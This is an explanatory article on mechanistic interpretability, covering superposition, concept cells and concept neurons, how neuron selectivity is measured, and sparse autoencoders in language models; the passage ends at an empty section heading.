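# Concept neurons and step-by-step computation inside large neural networks

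## Background: neurons, layers and three separate questions

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. It learns the multipliers, called weights, from examples instead of having a programmer set them. The largest networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, stack dozens of near-identical layers, and their design doesn't assign any part to the idea of a dog, to grammar, or to the second step of a sum. Yet researchers keep finding more order inside trained networks than this design suggests. Some units respond mainly to one recognisable concept, much as certain cells in the human brain do. Some components behave rather like variables in a computer program, and some answers seem to take shape in stages, from one layer to the next. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies this structure,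 aims to recover the computation inside a trained network, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It does no processing of its own, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector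 at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a single pass and produces one token.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work side by side and copy information from one token position to another. Write x_j for the stream at position j, and A_ij for the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head then adds

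W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

to the stream at position i. The shares A_ij settle where the head copies from, and the matrices W_V and W_O settle what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two matters are separable, which becomes important once the talk turns to variables: a head can pick out a position for one reason and copy whatever happens to stand there.

The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through an activation function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. An MLP works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream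 has dimensions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

The activation function also makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron represents. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same, so no single coordinate of the stream is special. Rotating the MLP neurons in the same way would change the model's behavior, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

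Within a single pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 10 reads the stream as layers 1 to 9 left it, but layer 5 cannot use anything layer 10 adds. Suppose layer 20 is the first to identify Texas as the state Dallas is in, while the only weights that link Texas to its capital are in layer 8. The model cannot use that link, because layer 8 has already run. The same limit applies at later token positions, where the attention heads in layer 8 can read only what layers 1 to 7 wrote at earlier positions.

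The induction head, which continues repeated sequences, is a simple example of this dependence. When a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and later "Mrs", the head raises the score of "Okafor". First, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked with "Mrs". The induction head then attends to the position with that mark and copies the name there. It can't find that position without the earlier head's mark. In the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, induction heads appeared only when there were at least two attention layers.

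A model can get around the one-way flow through its layers by writing out its reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought). Each written token re-enters at layer 1, so every layer can use it. But each token holds little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts one token at about 15 bits, compared with about 40,960 bits for an internal vector of 2,560 numbers. The second figure is raw storage capacity, and the model may keep far less information there.

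### Local and distributed codes

A network can store a concept in one neuron or in a pattern across many. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) illustrates both with NETtalk, an early network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that learned to pronounce written English.

NETtalk takes a window of seven letters as input and must pronounce the middle one. Each of the seven positions has its own pool of units, with one unit per letter. To enter a "w" in the third position, the program switches on the "w" unit in the third pool and leaves the rest of that pool at zero. This is a local code. The output is a speech sound, and each output unit stands for a phonetic property. For the vowel in "we", the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" are at 1, while those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" are at 0. This is a distributed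 code, because each unit takes part in many sounds.

Local codes are easy to read but need many units. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* explains that such a code requires one unit for every element in every position. For 26 letters in seven positions, that is 182 units, of which seven are active at a time. The code can't represent a string of eight letters, and similar letters don't get similar codes. A distributed code needs fewer units (ten on-off units have 1,024 possible patterns), and it can give similar things similar patterns, so that what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

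NETtalk's output also shows that whether a code is local depends on the concept. The vowel has a distributed code, with no unit of its own, but one unit exactly matches the property "front" (of the mouth).

### Superposition

A distributed code can represent more concepts than a layer has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied features, which are directions in a layer's activations that each stand for one concept. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold more features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition.

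Their smallest networks compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then approximate x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With three equally important and equally rare features and two neurons, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the feature directions 120 degrees apart. Feature A can point along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87), with the bias b set to zero. The two neurons have no ReLU, so their values can be negative. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the products. A feature with value 1 adds 1 to its own readout and −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) to each of the others.

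| Active features | The two neurons | Readout of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active at 1, the network recovers the right pair at half strength. If A is at 1 and B is only at 0.4, B's readout is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so ReLU sets it to zero and B is lost. When all three are active at 1, they cancel and every readout is zero.

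So the scheme helps only when features are rare. If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on 0.7% of inputs. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments. When features were common, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions and placed them at right angles. When features were rare, the networks packed in more, and five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. A purely linear network never gains from packing in extra features, because it cannot remove the interference.

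Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. In the triangle, the second neuron goes up for B and down for C, even though B and C may be unrelated. But the networks were tiny and their data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results generalise to real networks. The interference also affects the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central issue for anyone who wants to go from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the whole model.

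### What "symbolic" means

Storing a feature neatly is not enough to make it a symbol. The usual standard for a symbol goes back to 1988, when connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, was gaining ground. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued that such networks could not be the architecture of thought, though they might be the hardware it runs on.

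They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" with a link to a node labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. In the classical machine, the expression for A is literally part of the expression for "A and B", and one rule covers every case, however complicated P and Q are. In the connectionist machine, the labels have no effect on what the machine does, and inferring C from "C and D" would require a separate link between two other nodes.

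A network that records only which words are present represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" identically. One fix is to give each node a role as well as a content, such as John-as-subject or Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn had two objections. First, Mary-as-subject and Mary-as-object are now separate primitives with nothing in common except their labels. Second, the fix fails for longer thoughts, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates exactly the same nodes as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific nodes would distinguish these two, but the number of nodes would then grow like the number of possible sentences.

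Paul Smolensky, a connectionist cognitive scientist, agreed that language needs this sort of structure but argued that distributed networks can have it. Each pool in NETtalk's input already acts as a variable. The third pool, for example, is a slot that can hold any letter. Smolensky proposed spreading both the slots and their contents over all the units, and binding each slot to its content by multiplying their patterns together (the tensor product of his title). He thought the processing could stay massively parallel, with many soft constraints acting at once, instead of applying rules one after another.

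This exchange suggests three marks of a symbol. First, its parts keep their identity in different combinations, so "Mary" is the same part in "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary". Second, it has variables that can take any value, including one that has never filled that slot before. Third, operations depend on a part's role and not on its content, so P follows from "P and Q" whatever P is.

Real systems meet the standard to varying degrees. Induction heads come fairly close to meeting the last criterion, since their copying is largely independent of content, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* But both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Researchers disagree about whether modern networks have answered the 1988 challenge.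 Griffiths and colleagues hold that networks now match people on the traditional tests of combining familiar parts in new ways, while *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) defends the view that human-like compositionality is still missing. Even if Griffiths and colleagues are right about behaviour, that does not establish what mechanism produces it. They call for a better understanding of that mechanism, which requires looking inside the networks.

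### Three questions that come apart

There are three separate questions in the claim that a language model has a Texas neuron and uses it to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. The first is whether the concept is localised, so that one neuron or a few carry it. The second is whether the network uses it as a symbol, with the marks just described. The third is whether the network takes its steps in order, so that one layer produces an intermediate result that a later layer depends on.

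Fodor and Pylyshyn had already distinguished these questions. They warned that spreading a representation over many units does not give it meaningful parts, because a pattern can represent a single unanalysed thing, just as one unit can. They also held that a symbolic system can perform its operations one at a time or many at once.

Suppose a spam filter has one unit for each word and computes its score as a weighted sum of those units. Its "invoice" unit is a clear concept neuron, so the concept is localised. The answer to the other two questions is no, because the filter has no slots, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score, and it computes that score without intermediate steps.

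Suppose a network stores sentences the way Smolensky proposed, with each pairing of noun and role spread over all its neurons. Multiplying by one fixed matrix can swap the subject and object, whatever the nouns are. This operation is symbolic, even though no neuron is dedicated to a particular noun and the swap takes a single step.

Something like this seems to occur in large models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, while it processed sentences such as "The spy helped the clever poet". After the edit, the model responded as if the sentence had been "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the intended change appeared about 90% of the time. This is good evidence of structure with roles but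 weaker evidence against localisation, because each edit altered every number in the vectors concerned and would also have succeeded if a few of those numbers produced most of the effect.

A hypothetical two-layer network that has memorised its geography can compute in ordered steps without concept neurons or variables. The first layer turns the pattern for Dallas into the pattern for Texas, and the second turns that into the pattern for Austin, so the second step depends on the first. There is no Texas neuron because all the patterns overlap on the same neurons. There is also no variable, because the network has only memorised individual links and can't give the capital of a state that was absent from training.

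Layers always run in sequence by design, so their order alone is not evidence that a network reasons in steps. Zhu and colleagues describe a theory in which shallow layers extract features, middle layers carry out logical operations and deep layers integrate the results, as a hidden counterpart to a written chain of thought. The layers could instead be making small corrections to an early guess, or computing several parts of the answer in parallel. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to find an intermediate result and show that later layers depend on it.

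### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. To test whether a layer encodes the language of a text, the researcher collects activations on French and English passages, trains the probe on some of them and checks its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the network uses it.

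Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output with an uninformative value such as its average, to see what changes. The result can easily mislead, as the triangle of features shows. Fixing the first neuron at zero removes feature A completely but leaves B and C at three quarters of their strength, so an experimenter who tested mostly A would report an "A neuron". Fixing the second neuron at zero instead leaves A untouched but makes B and C indistinguishable, because either one now gives a readout of 0.25 for both. The same two neurons can therefore look specialised or shared, depending on which one the experimenter removes and which features they test.

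Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test what it causes. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of the state containing San Francisco is", save the activation at one layer and position, and insert it while the model processes the same sentence about Dallas. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the copied activation carries information that the answer depends on. That information might be "California", or it might already be "Sacramento". To find out, the researcher can insert the activation while the model answers a different question, about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the activation represents California, the answer should change to Los Angeles.

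## Recordings of neurons that respond to single concepts

The simplest way to look for concept neurons is to present many different inputs and record which ones activate each neuron. Neuroscientists did this in people years before anyone tried it on language models, and their results still shape what researchers expect from artificial neurons.

### Concept cells in the human brain

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team noted which pictures made a cell fire, and later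 the same day showed three to eight different views of what each of those pictures depicted.

One cell fired in response to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman and her written name. The name shares no visual features with her face, so the cell can't have been responding to a shape or a colour. In a third recording, the responses matched the patient's beliefs. They occurred for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

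The team recorded 993 units, each of which was one cell or a few cells whose signals the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and only 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight of those 51 responded to two different people or things. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another cell that responded to Oprah Winfrey's picture, to her written and spoken name and, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

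Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one cell per person. If each cell responded to only one of 10,000 things, 94 pictures would activate only about 1% of cells, yet 13% of the units responded. The team chose familiar people and then reused pictures that had already produced responses, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. They wrote *a* for the fraction of all stimuli that a cell responds to, and began by treating every value of *a* as equally likely. If a cell then responds to r of S pictures, the probability of each value is proportional to

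aʳ · (1 − a)^(S − r)

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the likelihood peaks at 1%, but 3% is still about 40% as likely as the peak. Because one cell gives such an imprecise estimate, the researchers extended the calculation to whole sessions, including the cells that never responded. With 1,425 units from 11 patients, the most likely range for *a*, the fraction of things a cell responds to, was 0.2% to 1%, with a mean of 0.54%. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things, so at 0.54% each cell would respond to some 50 to 150 of them. Such a cell would also have about a 65% chance of not responding to any of 80 unrelated pictures. The Aniston cell could therefore have dozens of other triggers even though it responded to almost none of the other pictures.

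The calculation assumes that all cells have the same *a*, which seems wrong, since it predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session and the recordings had about eight. Waydo and colleagues also regard their figure as an upper bound, because electrodes miss silent cells and the patients saw mostly familiar things. If the cells signal that something is familiar or recent, each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things currently in memory. So the Aniston cell probably had other triggers, but the sampling argument doesn't prove it. Either way, the code is sparse, because each concept activates a small share of the cells, though that share may still amount to millions.

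### Face, cat and sentiment neurons

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether an artificial network could develop a similar neuron for faces from unlabelled images. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct 10 million still frames from YouTube videos, under a penalty that favoured sparse activity.

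The team then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They counted an image as a face when the neuron's activation passed a threshold, and used the best of 20 thresholds. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, but labelling every image "no face" would be right 64.8% of the time, and the best of 100,000 simple filters sampled at random from the training images reached 74%. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5% when the team retrained the network without images of faces, which is stronger evidence that the original network had learned something about faces. The best cat neuron scored 74.8% on a test set with the same proportion of positives, only ten points better than labelling every image "no cat".

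Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a much clearer case, a single neuron that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. They spent a month training a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text in order and updates the same neurons at each step, and this one had 4,096 of them. They then trained a simple classifier on the neurons, with a penalty for using many of them, and one neuron stood out. A threshold on this neuron alone separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons. Fixing the neuron's value also made the network write positive or negative reviews, depending on the value chosen.

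A single number therefore held nearly everything the network retained about the sentiment of these reviews. But the network was trained only on product reviews, where the writer's opinion matters to almost every sentence. The accuracy test also compared only positive with negative reviews, so it could not show whether the neuron responded to anything else.

The closest artificial parallel to the Halle Berry cell came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported CLIP neurons that respond to the same concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Such neurons are unsurprising in CLIP, because matching images with captions rewards linking a face to a name.

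### Surveys of language models

We can't tell from a few examples how common such neurons are. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for more than 100 features, including French text and people's occupations, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which predict a feature from a limited number of neurons. A probe limited to one neuron identifies the neuron that best predicts the feature.

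Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to specialise in one kind of context. One was active on French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in programs written in Go. The early layers showed superposition in a working language model. Single neurons there distinguished phrases such as "social security" almost perfectly from the same words used apart, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because their other triggers differed.

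The effect of model size varied by concept. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, others seemed to split into several narrower concepts, and many hardly changed.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) chose neurons by comparing models rather than by starting from a list of concepts. They used five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will match by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they got from random mixtures of the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the four other models.

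Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2% in GPT2-small. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Many responded to one word or word fragment, some to a letter of the alphabet (18 of the 26 letters had one), and others to a comma in the previous token or to places in Canada or Japan. They also seem fairly stable during training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% remain universal at later stages.

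One to five per cent is a small share for models that differ only in their starting weights. But the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the test would miss a concept that two models represent with different mixtures of neurons. The result is therefore better evidence against treating neurons as the natural unit of analysis than against the idea that models share concepts.

### Measuring selectivity

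The quickest way to interpret a neuron is to read its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active. This can be very misleading because those examples may show only a small part of what the neuron responds to. One neuron in the smallest model of the 2023 survey responded to many unrelated phrases, but 16 of its top 20 examples in a search of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

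Average precision uses the whole ranking of inputs by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest. At each input that shows the concept, we calculate the share of inputs so far that show it, and then we average these shares. If two of ten passages are about Texas and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues used another measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Texas example it is 14/16, or 0.875. If the other passages were ten times as common, with the same spread of activations, the second Texas passage would drop from fourth place to 22nd and the average precision would fall to 0.55, but the ROC area would remain 0.875. A high ROC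 area therefore doesn't mean that most of a neuron's strong responses are to the concept.

Rare concepts make this problem severe. Suppose a neuron fires (its activation passes some threshold) on 95% of passages about Texas and on 1% of all others, and one passage in a thousand is about Texas. In 100,000 passages:

| | Passages | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| About Texas | 100 | 95 |
| About anything else | 99,900 | 999 |

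Only 95 of the 1,094 firings, or about 9%, concern Texas. In a test set where half the passages are about Texas, 99% of the same neuron's firings would concern Texas. The label "Texas neuron" therefore fits well only when passages about Texas are common.

Gurnee and colleagues ran into a real case in 2023. They measured neurons by precision (the share of firings that concern the concept), recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that make the neuron fire) and F1, which combines the two as

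F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but Gurnee and colleagues counted its raw activations and found that paper titles accounted for fewer than half of them. The rest were section titles, which had been too rare among the non-title examples to affect the score. The mistake was mild in this case because the neuron still had a single, broader meaning, whereas the imaginary Texas neuron's other 999 firings might have nothing in common.

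A fuller check examines the neuron's response to ordinary text across its whole range of activations. In the same study, probes found neurons for particular kinds of athlete. Averaging each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary showed that most of them responded to anything connected with the athlete's sport. The supposed hockey-player neuron was apparently a Canada neuron, and the two are hard to tell apart in a dataset of athletes' names.

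### Meanings that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron can seem to respond to different concepts depending on the dataset used to examine it. They took one neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and read the sentences that activated it most in several collections of text. Among 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, the top examples suggested that the neuron responded to questions about what song titles mean. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the top examples suggested another clear meaning, unrelated to song titles. The top examples from a collection of books suggested a third.

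Nothing in the model had changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences that English allows. The sentences in a collection that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore share a theme even if the neuron has a broader meaning or several unrelated ones. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that the neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, so the problem was not confined to one neuron.

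Using varied text makes it less likely that a consistent pattern in a neuron's strongest examples comes from a single source. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token, using the Pile, a large collection that combines many kinds of text. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two parts of the collection. The paper acknowledges that the pattern could still be an illusion for a neuron whose strongest activations occur in only one kind of text.

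In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) suggest that part of the trouble comes from giving each neuron a single label. They recorded activations in four language models on datasets with known categories, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. For each category, they ranked the neurons by activation and called the top 30% salient. In GPT-2, the salient neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

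Within a single neuron, however, the categories often had different typical activations. Across the stories in one category, a neuron's activation roughly followed a bell curve, and for the most salient neurons the curves for different categories had limited overlap. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each category a range,

mean ± 2.5 standard deviations

which covers nearly 99% of a bell curve. In a neuron of the Llama-3.2-3B model that they associate mostly with science and technology, stories near the middle of the range were about microprocessors. Near the top were technology stories with a business side, about things like subscription plans. Anyone who read only the top examples would have got a slightly wrong idea of the neuron. Switching off only the activations in one category's range also did less damage to the other categories than switching off whole neurons.

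Haider and colleagues' approach improves on using a single label, but it is weaker evidence about concept neurons than it appears. They use "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's hidden state. In a transformer, these are coordinates of the residual stream, none of which is special, so there was little reason to expect each one to represent a single concept. Their salience test would also count a coordinate that is large on every input as salient for every category.

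The ranges can also overlap substantially. If two categories have bell curves of equal width whose means are two standard deviations apart, about 69% of the activations from one fall inside the range assigned to the other. Four kinds of news story may each fit in their own part of the scale, but ordinary text has thousands of topics. A Texas neuron's activations on Texas passages might lie between 3 and 4, but the base-rate problem remains if enough other passages also produce an activation of 3.5.

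### Responding to a concept and using it

It is easier to disprove that a neuron responds to a single concept than to prove it with recordings. A few clear exceptions are enough to show that a neuron responds to more than Texas, but no sample can rule out a trigger too rare to appear in it. Searching for exceptions is much easier in artificial networks than in brains, because a researcher can run billions of tokens through a model, while a session with a patient lasts about half an hour. Researchers still have to decide what counts as an exception. For example, the French neuron also fires at French names in English text, which could be an error or could mean that its concept is slightly broader than the French language.

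Recording a neuron also doesn't show how its activation affects the rest of the network. For this reason some researchers define concept neurons by their effects, as Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) do in *NEAT*. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron. In the last layers of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were far more active when the next token was a year, such as 1970. From the recordings alone, one would expect these neurons to help the model predict years, but their output weights lower the score of every year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and so correct for other neurons that have already raised its score.

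## Concepts carried by groups of neurons: sparse autoencoders and their random baselines

If most neurons have no single clear meaning because of superposition, recording one neuron at a time will not reveal the directions that represent concepts. Since 2023, researchers have usually looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Sparse autoencoders have produced some of the best-known findings about the inside of language models. But autoencoders with partly random weights, and autoencoders applied to untrained models, can score almost as well on several of the usual tests.

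### From activations to features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to study the 512 neurons of a small transformer with a single layer. The input x is the list of the neurons' activations at one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list, in their main example 4,096 numbers:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

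Each of the 4,096 units, which researchers call latents, has its own list of 512 weights e_i and its own offset c_i. The vector b is the same for every input. After training, ReLU sets most of the f_i to zero on any one input, so the list is a sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents that remain:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

Here d_i is the direction that latent i adds. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

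|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every unit of activity. Without this penalty, the problem would have no single answer, because infinitely many combinations of the 4,096 directions add up to the same 512 numbers.

In the triangle of features from the background section, the two neurons are at (1, 0) when only feature A is active. A latent with direction (1, 0) rebuilds this exactly with an activity of 1, which incurs a penalty of λ. When A and B are both active, the neurons are at (0.5, 0.87). Separate latents for A and B would each need an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild the same point with a penalty of only λ. So if A and B often occur together, training favours a latent for the combination, even though the network stores two features.

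A researcher who says that a latent stands for Korean text is claiming that Korean text shifts the 512 neurons in the fixed proportions given by d_i, on top of whatever else is shifting them. No single neuron has to be selective for Korean. If nearly all of d_i lay on one neuron, the latent would amount to a concept neuron, so the method doesn't rule out local codes. Most later autoencoders are trained on the residual stream, where no coordinate is special, so the claim there is only about a direction.

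Researchers often call the latents "features", but using separate words is useful because the main dispute is whether the latents match any features the model has.

### The first dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid the problem by training language models in which few neurons were active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic, because training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never coincide, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A occurs, but must otherwise split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between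 two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of a language model's activations, without changing the model itself, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many latents were much easier to describe than this neuron, and Bricken and colleagues argued in detail that several had specific effects on the model's output and matched no single neuron. These effects are a useful check because the autoencoders' training did not use the model's output.

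In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team held this latent at ten times its highest normal activity and asked the model to describe its own physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent influences what the model writes about, but weaker evidence about normal processing, in which the latent never reaches such a large value.

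Steering also doesn't require an autoencoder. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues later found that ordinary prompting steered models better than autoencoder latents did. A reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes this finding.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits a concept that a smaller one represents with a single latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the one-layer transformer, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for the digits in such strings, one for the letters, and one for strings that encode readable text. All three are sensible categories, so no dictionary size is obviously the one that lists the model's own concepts.

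Feature absorption is harder to notice. kubadvorak's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* gives the example of a latent that generally fires on words starting with L but not on "lion", because a separate "lion" latent already carries that part of the signal.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and adds them together when it reads "lion". Two separate latents would have a total activity of 2. One latent that points halfway between the directions needs an activity of only √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the activation just as well. The merged latent is never wrong, because "lion" always starts with L. But the general "starts with L" latent then doesn't activate on "lion", an exception that would be hard to guess from its strongest examples, and switching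 it off would leave the model's representation of the first letter of "lion" intact.

### Comparing latents with single coordinates

Even with these faults, latents might be better units of analysis than the coordinates of a model's hidden state. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five datasets with known categories.

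For each category, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation and counted how many of these units all the categories shared. For four parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the overlap was around 38% among the coordinates of Gemma-2-2B and around 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents.

A shared unit might still have different activations for different categories, so they also measured separability:

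D = √( [H(M) − average of H(f_c)] / log₂ k )

Here f_c is the distribution of a unit's activations within category c, M is the mixture of the k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of spread. D is 0 if all the distributions coincide, because the mixture is then no more spread out than they are, and 1 if they don't overlap at all. On four kinds of news story, D averaged 0.366 for the model's coordinates, 0.650 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.709 for one with about 65,000 latents. The gain was smallest for emotions, where the average rose from 0.322 to 0.446 with the larger autoencoder.

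Part of this gain could come from the scoring. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever a unit is active for only one category. A coordinate of the hidden state rarely meets this condition because it is almost never exactly zero, but a latent that is usually zero can easily meet it. If 40% of latents scored 1 for this reason and the rest were no better than the model's coordinates, the average for news would be about 0.62. Some of those latents may really be selective, but others may have fired too few times for a second category to appear.

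The practical benefit of using latents also depended on how the researchers intervened. When they reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target category, intervening on latents worked better than intervening on the model's coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. Latents did better in only 19 of 40 when the researchers switched units off completely.

### Recovering known features

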